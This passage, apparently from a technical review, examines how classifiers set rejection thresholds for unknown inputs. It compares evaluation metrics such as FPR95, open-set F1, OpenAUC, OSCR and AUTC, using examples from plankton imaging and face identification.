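This is zero for a rule that rejects everything. Balanced F1 led to stricter thresholds that caught more wrong predictions, and the geometric mean led to fewer needless rejections.

Tuning on the target threat alone gave the best results. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse, because examples of the target became a small part of the mixture. A tuning set with all nine threats did no better than one without the target.

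Using generic threats alone helped with balanced F1 but hurt with the geometric mean, so Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each approach. Ordinary images with the geometric mean did significantly better on the geometric mean than generic threats with balanced F1, and the two did not differ significantly on F1. Dang and colleagues recommend using only ordinary data when the threat is unknown.

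One example suggests why the generic collection did badly. The collection contained both heavily altered images that the classifier still named correctly and almost invisible alterations that caused mistakes. The scores of right and wrong predictions were therefore much more spread out than for the target threat, and the best threshold for the mixture was wrong for the target.

The recommendation has limits. The statistical tests compare ranks across 216 cases, so they show how consistently one approach wins but not by how much. A pool of blurred images, attacks and new classes is also a strange choice if only new classes matter. Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower collection might work better, but they did not test one. Ordinary images gave them relevant examples of what to reject because their target was misclassification, but such images provide no examples for someone who wants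 to reject only unknown classes.

### When the known examples are at fault

A threshold can fail in use even when the stand-ins are realistic. In *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) studied classifiers that identify what a user wants from a dialogue system. They used seven datasets and chose each threshold to maximise the sum of accuracy on known requests and the share of unknown requests rejected.

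They first tuned the threshold on the same validation examples they had used for the classifier, then repeated the work with a third of the known validation examples reserved for the threshold. The table shows test results for questions from bank customers, with three quarters of the classes known.

| Score | AUROC, reused examples | Accuracy, reused examples | Accuracy, reserved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
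| MSP | 0.867 | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Energy | 0.865 | 82.5% | 82.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.906 | 44.3% | 83.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.899 | 36.3% | 83.6% |

The two distance-based scores had the best AUROCs but led to by far the worst decisions. On one dataset that Khosla and Gangadharaiah plotted, unknown requests had similar Mahalanobis scores in the validation and test sets, but known requests looked much more familiar in the validation set than in the test set. The threshold was therefore too strict for the test set. They suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation examples.

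The cause may be more direct for cosine similarity, which compares each request with the validation examples, so a known validation example can match itself perfectly. That would explain its validation AUROC of 1.000 on all seven datasets. As with training scores, the solution is to set the threshold with known examples used for nothing else. The study provides less evidence about poor stand-ins, because its validation unknowns were similar to its test unknowns.

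### Stand-ins from another dataset

*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves out OOSA. The paper studies fine-grained problems, such as recognising bird species when the unknown classes are other birds, or aircraft models when the unknown classes are other aircraft. It argues that the stand-ins OOSA needs often come from a different dataset, so the threshold has little to do with the boundary between known and unknown classes in the actual problem.

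This is a good argument against poorly chosen stand-ins, since a threshold that separates birds from cars will probably be too lenient for unfamiliar birds. But OOSA doesn't require stand-ins from a different dataset. A builder with 100 known bird species could leave 20 out of training and use them to tune the threshold. Bahavan and colleagues define an alternative measure, the share of known inputs named correctly when the rule accepts 5% of unknown ones, but it uses the test unknowns to set the threshold. They also tuned a setting of their training method on unknowns from different datasets. That may be less risky than tuning a threshold, but it relies on a similar assumption.

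Their results show that the difficulty of the unknowns can affect the choice of score as well as the threshold. With one training method on the aircraft dataset, PostMax had a higher AUROC than MSP on the easy unknown classes (0.863 against 0.844) but a lower one on the hard classes (0.757 against 0.780). A builder comparing the two scores on easy stand-ins would choose PostMax, even if most of the real unknowns were hard.

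Other recent tests give mixed support to the original OOSA results. *COSTARR* (2025) still uses the metric, but mainly with a different validation set, and describes the original validation process as "contaminated". Zhao and colleagues tested PostMax on network traffic and say they followed the original settings. On one dataset, it rejected nearly every unknown sample but handled only 32% of known samples correctly. On another, it handled 77% of known samples correctly but accepted 69% of unknown ones. The threshold was apparently far too strict on the first dataset, and the score probably separated known from unknown samples poorly on the second. Neither paper directly tests whether the reversals between AUROC and OOSA recur on newer networks.

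### When stand-ins are worth using

Stand-ins are most useful when the builder can name the likely unknowns. A plankton laboratory knows that its instrument will photograph bubbles and fibres, so it can collect images of both. If it also expects unlisted organisms, it should hold out some known classes and check each group's results separately, because an average over all the stand-ins could hide a high false acceptance rate for bubbles.

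If the threshold barely changes from one plausible set of stand-ins to another, the builder can be fairly confident in it. If it changes a lot, or if the only stand-ins available are generic images from the internet, it seems better to set the threshold from known data, with an explicit limit on false rejections, and to use the stand-ins only to estimate a range of false acceptance rates.

The threshold can also be set from unlabelled inputs, without stand-ins, but this can work badly when unknowns are rare. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies Otsu's method, an image-thresholding technique, to the scores in each batch. The method picks the threshold that makes the scores within each of the two resulting groups as similar as possible. In the normal model, this gives the ideal threshold of 1.00 when half of the inputs are unknown. But the method always divides the batch in two,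 so when only 1% of inputs are unknown, it puts the threshold at about 0.03 and rejects nearly half of the known inputs. Stand-ins weighted by a rough estimate of the prevalence of unknowns would do much better, even if they were not very realistic.

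## Testing the decisions and not only the ranking

However the builder sets the threshold, the finished rule needs to be tested on new inputs from the known classes and on unknown classes that weren't used to set the threshold. The result depends on what the metric counts, which can differ even between metrics with the same name. Some metrics give a good score to a rule that accepts every unknown input.

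### One rule at two prevalences

In the normal model used throughout, the threshold that rejects 5% of known inputs also rejects 64% of unknown ones. The table shows what this rule does with 10,000 inputs.

| Prevalence | Known inputs rejected | Unknown inputs rejected | All rejections | Rejections that are right | Accepted inputs that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 64 | 559 | 11% | 0.4% |
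| 20% | 400 | 1,280 | 1,680 | 76% | 8.7% |

When 1% of the images show unknown organisms, a biologist who checks the rejected images finds almost eight known organisms for every unknown one. At 20%, about three quarters of the rejections are correct, but the records are worse because 720 unknowns are accepted instead of 36. The AUROC is 0.92 and FPR95 is 36% in both cases. The F1 for detecting unknowns, which combines the share of rejections that are correct with the share of unknowns rejected, rises from 0.19 to 0.70.

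A test set does not need the same prevalence as the application. It usually needs a higher one, because a test with ten unknown images says very little about false acceptance. The tester can measure FR and FA separately and then calculate the share of rejections that would be right at any prevalence:

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FA})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FA}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FR}}$$

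This works as long as the known and unknown inputs in the test resemble those the classifier receives in use. It is not possible if a paper reports only an F1 score or overall accuracy.

### What the common metrics assume

| Metric | What it measures | Threshold it assumes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | Share of unknowns accepted | The one that accepts 95% of known test inputs | Wrong names, and errors from setting the threshold in advance |
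| Open-set F1 | How precisely and completely the rule names known classes | One chosen threshold, often the best on the test data | Whether the rule rejects any unknowns |
| Youden's index | One minus the sum of two error rates | One chosen threshold, often the one with the highest index | Prevalence and costs |
| Normalized accuracy | Weighted average of accuracy on known and unknown inputs | One chosen threshold | The separate error rates |
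| Open-set classification rate curve | Known inputs named correctly at each false acceptance rate | Every threshold | How to find the threshold for a chosen point |
| OpenAUC | Area under that curve | Every threshold | Performance at the threshold in use |
| AUTC | Average of the two error rates as the threshold moves from 0 to 1 | Every threshold between 0 and 1, equally weighted | How much of the result comes from the scale of the scores |

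FPR95 is measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known inputs in the test set. A deployed rule has to use a threshold chosen on earlier data, and that threshold may reject more or less than 5% of the new known inputs.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, test a system that recognises radio transmitters by small hardware flaws that affect the signal. The system has to keep working when a different receiver picks the signal up. With a threshold that accepted 90% of test signals from known transmitters at the new receiver, it accepted 4.7% of signals from unknown transmitters. They call this rate FPR90 to distinguish it from the deployment false acceptance rate, which is measured at a threshold fixed beforehand.

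That threshold accepted 80% of known validation signals from the old receiver and 0.75% of unknown signals from the new one. A threshold that aims to keep 80% of known signals is stricter than one that keeps 90%, so the lower rate does not show that the deployed rule beat the benchmark. The change of receiver could also raise false rejections above the intended 20%, so a reader needs both error rates at the deployed threshold.

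### Good scores for rules that accept unknowns

Open-set F1 extends an ordinary measure of classification. For copepods, precision is the share of images named copepod that really show copepods, and recall is the share of copepod images that get the right name. If $P$ and $R$ are the averages of precision and recall over the known classes, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A bubble lowers the precision for copepods if the rule classifies it as a copepod, and it does not enter the formula if the rule rejects it.

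*OpenAUC* (2022) proves that this can make very different rules look equally good. Suppose a test contains 200 known images and 50 unknown ones:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Known images with the right name | 150 | 150 |
| Known images with a wrong name | 50 | 0 |
| Known images rejected | 0 | 50 |
| Unknown images accepted | 0 | 50 |
| Unknown images rejected | 50 | 0 |
| Open-set F1 from the pooled counts | 0.75 | 0.75 |

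Each rule assigns 200 names, gets 150 of them right, and misses 50 known images. The F1 is therefore the same, even though Rule A rejects every unknown image and Rule B rejects none. Suppose a rule calls a *Daphnia* a copepod and rejects a bubble. If it instead rejects the *Daphnia* and calls the bubble a copepod, the counts in the F1 formula also stay the same.

Whether Rule B is worse depends on what the classifier should reject. Each rule puts 50 wrong names into the records and rejects 50 images that would otherwise have received a wrong name. The two rules are therefore equally good if the target is to reject whatever the classifier would mislabel, as it is for Guérin and colleagues, but Rule B is useless to a laboratory that wants to find unlisted organisms.

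Other versions of F1 would give the two rules different scores. Detection F1 treats "unknown" as the class to find, so it is 1 for Rule A and 0 for Rule B. Moon and colleagues averaged F1 over the known classes plus an extra "unknown" class, which would also favour Rule A. A paper that reports an F1 should therefore specify which classes the score covers.

Youden's index has a similar ambiguity. *OpenAUC* analyses a version that combines average rates over the known classes and shows that the same exchange leaves it unchanged. In their plankton study, Chen and colleagues use the version for detecting unknowns:

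$$J(t) = 1 - \text{FR}(t) - \text{FA}(t)$$

This is 1 for Rule A and $-0.25$ for Rule B. The threshold with the highest $J$ has the smallest sum of error rates. By the earlier cost formula, it has the lowest cost only when $(1-\pi)c_R = \pi c_A$. At a prevalence of 1%, choosing it means treating a false acceptance as 99 times as bad as a false rejection.

Normalized accuracy avoids the exchange between Rules A and B by including the unknowns explicitly:

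$$\text{NAcc} = \lambda\,\text{AKS} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUS}$$

AKS and AUS stand for accuracy on known and unknown samples, and the tester chooses the weight $\lambda$. But in the formula that *OpenAUC* analyses, AUS is the precision of the rejections (correct rejections divided by *all* rejections), which can rise while the rule rejects fewer unknowns.

Suppose a rule rejects 60 of 100 unknown images along with 40 known ones, which gives an AUS of 0.60. A more lenient rule names those 40 known images correctly but also accepts 40 more unknowns under the same names. It rejects only 20 images, all of them unknown, so its AUS is 1.00. The gains and losses cancel in AKS, so normalized accuracy goes up even though the total number of wrong decisions is the same.

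The argument depends on that definition of AUS. If AUS were the share of unknown images that the rule rejects, as its name suggests, it would fall from 0.60 to 0.20. The paper also goes too far in stating its result for a rule that rejects no unknowns, because AUS would then be zero or undefined. Still, the tendency did appear in its experiments, where normalized accuracy on two of the datasets was highest when the rule rejected very few unknown images.

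Open-set F1 also barely changed with the difficulty of the unknowns. In a test that divided 200 kinds of birds into known classes and easy, medium and hard unknown classes, the AUROC of an ordinary softmax classifier fell from 0.80 on the easy unknowns to 0.67 on the hard ones. Its F1 only fell from 0.674 to 0.666, and the version of F1 based on pooled counts rose from 0.690 to 0.708. The F1 scores use the best threshold for each test set, so some of their stability may come from moving the threshold.

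### The open-set classification rate curve

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed a curve that shows naming and rejection together. They adapted it from a curve used in face recognition, where a system must both detect that a person is enrolled and identify that person. For every threshold, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against the false acceptance rate:

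$$\text{CCR}(t) = P(s(x) \le t \text{ and } \hat{k}(x) = y \mid \text{known}), \qquad \text{FA}(t) = P(s(x) \le t \mid \text{unknown})$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the class the classifier predicts and $y$ is the true class. The curve rises from left to right as the rule becomes more lenient. At the right end, the rule accepts everything, and CCR equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy on known classes.

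The curve shows how much a comparison depends on the operating point. Dhamija and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them with about 10,000 Devanagari characters as unknowns. The table gives the share of digits classified correctly for ordinary training and two alternatives. One adds a background class of Latin letters. The other, Objectosphere, uses the same letters to teach the network to respond weakly to anything that is not a digit.

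| Unknown characters accepted | Ordinary training | Background class | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 93.1% | 97.9% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 75.3% | 96.6% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 44.0% | 91.1% |

At a false acceptance rate of 10%, ordinary training is eight percentage points worse than Objectosphere. At 1%, the ordinarily trained network is practically unusable.

*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) calls CCR at a fixed false acceptance rate highly relevant to practice because engineers typically choose thresholds by that rate. But the threshold for this CCR comes from the scores of the test unknowns, so the result shows only what the score and classifier could achieve with a well-placed threshold. The paper also reports Operational Open-Set Accuracy, which uses a threshold chosen on validation data.

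The far left of the curve can depend on very few images. A false acceptance rate of 0.01% is one character in the Devanagari test, and two or three images in another test by Dhamija and colleagues, which used 26,032 photographs of house numbers. One strange or mislabelled image could change the reported CCR considerably. For a test with 4,500 unknown images, they sensibly gave no value at 0.01%.

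They also argue that a metric should not change when someone rescales the scores without changing their order. In one example, they squared all of a network's confidence values. A plot of accuracy against confidence then seemed to show an improvement, although the network made the same distinctions as before. The OSCR curves of the original and squared scores were identical.

### OpenAUC

A curve is awkward to put in a table or to optimise during training. *OpenAUC* therefore reduces it to the area underneath and shows that this area is a simple probability:

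$$\text{OpenAUC} = P\big(\hat{k}(x_K) = y_K \text{ and } s(x_U) > s(x_K)\big)$$

One measure is the probability that the classifier would name a random known input $x_K$ correctly and that a random unknown input $x_U$ has a higher score than $x_K$. The tester can compute it by raising the scores of all misnamed known inputs above those of every unknown input and then calculating an ordinary AUROC.

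Reporting accuracy and AUROC side by side doesn't provide the same information. Suppose the classifier would name a *Daphnia* correctly but would call a copepod a snail, and the test also contains a bubble with a score of 0.4:

| | Score of the *Daphnia* | Score of the copepod | Accuracy | AUROC | OpenAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

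With a threshold of 0.3, Score 1 accepts the *Daphnia* with the correct label and rejects the other two images. Score 2 rejects the *Daphnia* and accepts the copepod as a snail. Accuracy and AUROC are the same for both scores, because neither metric depends on *which* known images have the low scores.

OpenAUC cannot exceed either accuracy or AUROC, because a pair counts only if the known sample is classified correctly and the pair is ranked correctly. Readers can use this to check published results. Yao and colleagues report an area under the OSCR curve of 0.958 for a system whose accuracy on known transmitters is 0.909. This is impossible under their own formulas, so at least one of the two figures must measure something else.

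On the hard unknown birds, a network trained to increase OpenAUC scored 0.725 on that metric, compared with 0.708 for a strong baseline. AUROC also rose, from 0.763 to 0.781. Accuracy on known birds stayed at 86.2%, but open-set F1 fell slightly, from 0.783 to 0.781, so a comparison based on F1 would not have shown the improvement in ranking.

Like AUROC, however, OpenAUC does not test a threshold, so a rule with a terrible threshold has the same OpenAUC as one with an excellent threshold. *OpenAUC* does prove a link between the area and the error rates at a given threshold, which in the terms used here is

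$$\text{FA}(t) \le \frac{1 - \text{OpenAUC}}{\text{FR}(t)}$$

The guarantee is weak. With an OpenAUC of 0.95, it guarantees only that the rule accepts at most half of the unknowns when the false rejection rate is 10%, and it gives no limit when that rate is 5%.

An average over every threshold also includes many that nobody would use. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, where only low false acceptance rates matter, and suggests measuring the area over just those rates. Dhamija and colleagues found a similar problem with the area under precision–recall curves. Among algorithms that predict clicks on advertisements, the one with the largest area was the best at almost no level of recall. Two others had the same area, but one could not reach a precision above 0.5.

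### The area under the threshold curve

A metric that depends only on the order of the scores does not show how far apart the two groups are, and so misses the fragile decisions described earlier. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, consider this a serious omission. They proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1:

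$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FA}(t)\,dt\right)$$

A lower AUTC is better. It is 0 if every known input scores 0 and every unknown input scores 1, and 0.5 if the two groups have the same scores.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The integral of $\text{FR}(t)$ equals the average score of known inputs, $\bar{s}_K$, and the integral of $\text{FA}(t)$ equals one minus the average score of unknown inputs, $\bar{s}_U$. Therefore

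$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar{s}_K - \bar{s}_U}{2}$$

AUTC thus depends only on the difference between two averages, and rescaling the scores changes it. The table uses the eight scores from the earlier example, with known images at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and unknown images at 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Scores | Average, known | Average, unknown | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
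| Cubed | 0.063 | 0.412 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Divided by ten | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| After a very steep S-curve centred on 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

All four sets of scores allow the same decisions. Someone who wanted a better AUTC could apply the S-curve, which pushes scores below 0.35 towards 0 and higher ones towards 1. The lowest AUTC that any such rescaling can approach is half the smallest possible sum of FR and FA, or $(1-J)/2$, where $J$ is the highest Youden's index at any threshold. With ideal rescaling, AUTC would therefore depend only on $J$.

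Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to transformations of the scores. This is most serious for energy and Mahalanobis scores, which first need rescaling to lie between 0 and 1. If the tester divides by the largest score, one image with an extreme score can compress all the other scores into a narrow range and bring AUTC close to 0.5.

Their experiments also show how AUTC can lead to choosing the wrong model. They compared two detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN uses softmax confidence after adjusting the temperature and slightly altering the input, while SNGP replaces the output layer with one designed to be less certain far from the training data. They tested several sets of unknowns and set one common threshold using CIFAR-100 images.

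| Unknown images | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | FA when FR is 5% | FR and FA at the CIFAR-100 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ODIN | 0.991 | 0.34 | 4.3% | 19.6%, 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SNGP | 0.974 | 0.26 | 14.1% | 16.2%, 3.2% |
| House numbers | ODIN | 0.899 | 0.40 | 50.9% | 19.6%, 17.0% |
| House numbers | SNGP | 0.991 | 0.18 | 5.0% | 16.2%, 0.8% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, SNGP has the better (lower) AUTC. But when both detectors reject 5% of known images, SNGP accepts more than three times as many unknown images as the other detector. Its scores for known images are mostly close to 0, which lowers AUTC without improving the decisions.

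The same paper also recommends fixing one threshold without using the test unknowns and keeping it for every test set. This seems more useful than the metric, and the last column supports it. Resetting ODIN's threshold for each set to make the two error rates equal would put both at 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 18.5% on house numbers. With the common threshold, the false rejection rate is 19.6% in both tests, because the known images are the same. Separate thresholds would hide most of the false rejections that a user of the Tiny ImageNet result should expect.

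(The paper's error rate for ODIN on another set, LSUN, cannot be right. It gives 4.4% for both errors at one threshold, and then a false acceptance rate of 11.4% at a *stricter* threshold.)

### Testing the result that people use

The metrics so far count decisions about single images. A plankton survey uses those decisions to estimate how common each group is, and a rule that detects unknowns well can still produce poor estimates. Chen and colleagues tested this on three datasets: the Baltic zooplankton images described earlier (ZooScan), 63,074 images of Baltic phytoplankton (IFCB), and 17,940 images from a camera in a Swiss lake (ZooLake).

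They built artificial communities by drawing 500 images at a time. This let them vary the share of unknowns from 0 to 40% and change which groups were common, while keeping the classifier and the images the same. For each community they compared the true shares $p_i$ of the $K$ known groups and the unknowns with the shares $\hat{p}_i$ that the rule produced. Their error measure, Open-Set Community Distortion (OSCD), is

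$$\text{OSCD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K+1} |\hat{p}_i - p_i|$$

Suppose a community is 50% copepods, 30% *Daphnia* and 20% unknown, and the rule reports 40%, 25% and 35%. The differences are 10, 5 and 15 percentage points, so OSCD is 0.15. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so if the rule rejects ten copepods and labels ten fibres as copepods, OSCD is zero. This cancellation is fine for an abundance survey but not for someone who will look at the individual images.

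The errors do not reliably cancel out, because the classifier confuses particular unknowns with particular known groups. For example, it mostly labeled bivalves as snails, so a bloom of bivalves would look like a bloom of snails.

With MSP as the score, the AUROC on ZooScan was 0.92. The abundance error nevertheless varied by a factor of almost six, depending on the threshold:

| Aim when choosing the threshold | Abundance error on ZooScan |
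|---|---|
| Reject 95% of unknown validation images | 0.695 |
| Highest detection F1 on validation images | 0.498 |
| Accept 95% of known validation images | 0.135 |
| Lowest abundance error in validation communities | 0.119 |
| Oracle threshold | 0.117 |

In the test, the detection-F1 threshold kept only 43% of known organisms, while the threshold tuned on abundance kept 92%. Almost all of the F1 threshold's error came from underestimating the abundance of known groups. The top row shows the study's "FPR@95%" rule, which fixes the share of *unknown* images rejected and is the reverse of FPR95.

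Chen and colleagues attribute the bad results to a mismatch between detecting unknown images and estimating abundance, but their figures suggest that the threshold was also too strict. They report that a threshold that rejects 95% of unknown images also rejects 31% of known ones. If this figure describes the test images, as the AUROC beside it does, such a threshold could not have produced an abundance error of 0.695. To produce that error, the threshold chosen on validation images must have rejected about two thirds of known test images or more. The validation unknowns were probably much harder to tell from known organisms than the test unknowns, which would have made the chosen threshold stricter.

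Tuning on abundance had only a modest advantage over the rule that accepts 95% of known images. Averaged over five random draws of the communities, the error fell from 0.135 to 0.118 on ZooScan, from 0.154 to 0.142 on IFCB, and only from 0.121 to 0.120 on ZooLake. Changing the score helped more on ZooLake, where a distance score had an error of 0.091, even though MSP had the highest AUROC.

The benefit of tuning on ZooScan also depended on the makeup of the communities. When 40% of the images were unknown and the groups otherwise appeared in their usual proportions, tuning reduced the error from 0.148 to 0.110. When bubbles and fibres made up that 40%, tuning increased the error from 0.032 to 0.043, probably because the validation communities with unknowns did not include bubbles or fibres. Tuning also transferred poorly to communities drawn in the dataset's natural proportions, where unknowns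 made up 10% of the validation images but 71% of the test images.

The spread between the five draws was small, about 0.001 or less for most of these averages, which shows that the results do not depend on how the images happened to be grouped. But every draw reused the same images and classifier, so the small spread is little evidence that the results would hold in a new season or another stretch of water.

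The best threshold also depended on the question. With the threshold tuned on abundance, the classifier identified an average of 74% of the three most common groups in a community. With the one tuned to estimate the number of groups, it identified 82%, although the abundance error was nearly twice as high, at 0.229. The detection-F1 threshold lost more than half of the known organisms but did as well as the abundance threshold at finding the three most common groups. A laboratory should therefore run this kind of test with the quantity it will publish.

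### What to report

To judge a rejection rule, a reader needs its results at the threshold its builder would use in practice. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* comes close to providing them. It reports the final threshold, the accuracy on enrolled people and the share of strangers rejected, with results averaged over three random divisions of people into known and unknown.

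The confidence interval for the false acceptance rate should depend more on the number of unknown classes than on the number of images. Suppose a test has 200 images from each of five unknown classes, and the rule accepts 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of them. The average is 36%. Treating the 1,000 images as independent gives a 95% interval of 33% to 39%. Treating the five classes as the sample gives roughly 6% to 66%, which is a more realistic estimate of what to expect from new classes. The rate can also vary a lot between training runs. Yao and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 0.75% with a standard deviation of 0.72 percentage points over nine runs.

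Accuracy on accepted inputs is the share of assigned names that are right, including names given to unknown inputs. It depends on prevalence:

$$\text{accuracy on accepted inputs} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\text{CCR}}{(1-\pi)(1-\text{FR}) + \pi\,\text{FA}}$$

If the rule from the start of this section correctly classifies 98% of the known inputs it accepts, its accuracy on all accepted inputs is 97.6% when unknown inputs make up 1% of the data and 89.5% when they make up 20%.

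Comparing a threshold's error with that of the oracle threshold shows how much of the error comes from the choice of threshold. On ZooScan, the abundance-tuned threshold had an error of 0.119 against 0.117 for the oracle, so any large improvement would have to come from a better score or classifier. The detection-F1 threshold used the same score but had an error of 0.498, most of which a better threshold would have removed. The gap to the oracle depends on prevalence and on the weight given to each type of error, so an evaluation should state both.

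The checklist below uses the normal-model rule as an example, with 1,000 known test images and the five unknown classes just described.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold, with the score and model version | Reject if the score exceeds 1.64 |
| How the builder set it | 50th-largest of 999 calibration scores, no unknowns used |
| False rejection rate, with interval | 5.0% (3.8% to 6.5%) |
| False acceptance rate, with interval and range over classes | 36% (6% to 66%), from 10% to 70% by class |
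| Prevalence in the test and in use | 50% in the test, between 1% and 20% expected in use |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 97.6% at 1% prevalence, 89.5% at 20% |
| Gap to the oracle threshold, counting both errors equally | Per 10,000 inputs: 531 errors against 95 at 1% prevalence, almost no gap at 20% |

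## Keeping the threshold valid in use

The checklist describes a rule on the day of the test. After launch, the lens may get dirty, new organisms may arrive, or the laboratory may add a class. Any of these can change the error rates even if the threshold stays the same. The table shows three changes in the normal model, starting from the rule that rejects 5% of known inputs at a prevalence of 1%.

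| Change | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Accepted inputs that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% | 0.4% |
| Poorer images raise every score by 1 | 26% | 9% | 0.1% |
| New unknowns score 1 on average instead of 2 | 5% | 74% | 0.8% |
| Prevalence rises to 20% | 5% | 36% | 8.7% |

Someone who tracked only false rejections would notice the poorer images but neither of the other changes. Adding a known class usually means retraining the classifier, and the new scores need a new threshold.

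### Is this person in the database?

A face identification system compares a search photo with a database of enrolled people, who are its known classes, and returns the closest match. Someone who is not in the database also has a closest match, so the system needs a rule for deciding whether the match is good enough. The scores here measure similarity, so a higher threshold is stricter, the reverse of the convention used so far. A false rejection misses an enrolled person, and a false acceptance returns a match for someone who isn't enrolled.

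*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one threshold works when the photos and the database change. It uses mugshot-quality photos of 12,926 Black men. Its nine databases hold between 2,500 and 12,926 people, with one to four photos per person. The search photos come in four versions: original, blurred, and reduced to 18×18 or 14×14 pixels and enlarged again. Pairing each database with each version gives 36 scenarios.

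They used original photos and one of the databases to set a threshold of 0.495, which made the two error rates equal, and applied it in every scenario. For comparison, they also found the oracle threshold that equalised the errors in each scenario, which ranged from 0.296 to 0.519. The table shows the false rejection rate, then the false acceptance rate, for the database they used to set the fixed threshold.

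| Search photos | Fixed threshold of 0.495 | Oracle threshold | Agreement of ten matchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2%, 0.2% | 0.2%, 0.2% | 0%, 6.1% |
| 18×18 pixels | 67.0%, 0% | 10.5%, 10.8% | 15.8%, 3.3% |
| 14×14 pixels | 99.1%, 0% | 35.6%, 34.9% | 67.0%, 1.6% |

Across the nine databases, the fixed threshold accepted at least 98.9% of enrolled people with original photos but only 0.6% to 1.7% with 14×14 photos. It made no false acceptances with the degraded photos, so someone who checked only for those errors would have missed the problem.

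Lowering the threshold recovers only part of the loss, because the reduced detail worsened the ranking as well as shifting the scores. With 14×14 photos, the oracle threshold of 0.322 accepts 64% of enrolled people, but it also returns a match for 35% of people who are not enrolled.

Pangelinan and colleagues argue that no deployed system could adjust its threshold in this way, because nobody knows in advance what quality a photo will have. This claim seems too strong in the case of resolution, which software can measure when the photo arrives. The oracle thresholds depended mostly on photo quality and only slightly on the database, so a system could store a separate threshold for each resolution. This approach would be harder to use with real photos that combine blur with bad lighting, an awkward angle and a partly hidden face.

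Poor photos in the database can also be a problem. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that an official review found a "sizeable portion" of the custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic facial recognition.

### Larger databases and different searches

Every person added to a database is another chance for a stranger to find a lookalike. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability $f$ of exceeding the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, the false acceptance rate for a database of $N$ photos is

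$$\text{FA} = 1 - (1-f)^N$$

If $f$ is one in a million, the rate is 1% for 10,000 photos but almost 100% for 19 million. Real comparisons are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide. In tests by Pangelinan and colleagues, growing the database from 2,500 to 12,500 people raised the oracle threshold only from 0.472 to 0.495 for original photos. But they point out that some real databases are thousands of times larger than theirs.

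Policy can change prevalence. In 2025 a British police inspectorate recommended that forces search the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. A larger share of the additional searches might be for people who are absent from the databases. With 14×14 photos and the oracle threshold, 35% of acceptances are false if half of the searches are for absent people, and 83% if nine in ten are.

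### Agreement instead of a threshold

Pangelinan and colleagues propose running ten face matchers and accepting a match only if all ten rank the same person first. Every matcher should rank an enrolled person first, but the top match for someone who isn't enrolled should vary between matchers. With original photos and 12,926 people in the database, the ten matchers ranked an average of 1.0 different people first when the person was enrolled and 4.3 when they weren't.

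The table shows that agreement kept false acceptances low at every photo quality without any adjustment, but with original photos it accepted about 6% of absent people, compared with 0.2% for the threshold. An absent person is accepted when all ten matchers happen to agree; one sentence in the paper wrongly gives disagreement as the cause. With 14×14 photos, agreement missed two thirds of enrolled people.

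With enrolled and absent people counted equally, the method was about as accurate on degraded photos as an oracle threshold that equalised the two errors. The paper also reports thresholds chosen for the highest accuracy, and with 14×14 photos these beat the method by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points on the four databases with published results.

When agreement accepted an enrolled person from a 14×14 photo, it named the right person at least 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the oracle threshold. This is an advantage for an investigator, but the comparison is uneven because the oracle threshold accepted many more enrolled people, including harder cases. A stricter threshold would also have correctly named a larger share of the enrolled people it accepted. Agreement also used ten matchers, while each threshold decision used one, so a threshold on the average of ten scores would have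 been a fairer comparison.

The method's settings must still be chosen. With only two matchers, original photos and one photo per person, it accepted 35% of people who were not enrolled, instead of 6%. With 14×14 photos, going from two matchers to ten cut the share of enrolled people accepted from 52% to 28%. Allowing the matchers to name two or three different people would accept more people, both enrolled and not. Changing the number of matchers or the agreement required therefore reduces one error but increases the other, as changing a threshold does, although the best settings may vary less with photo quality than the best threshold does.

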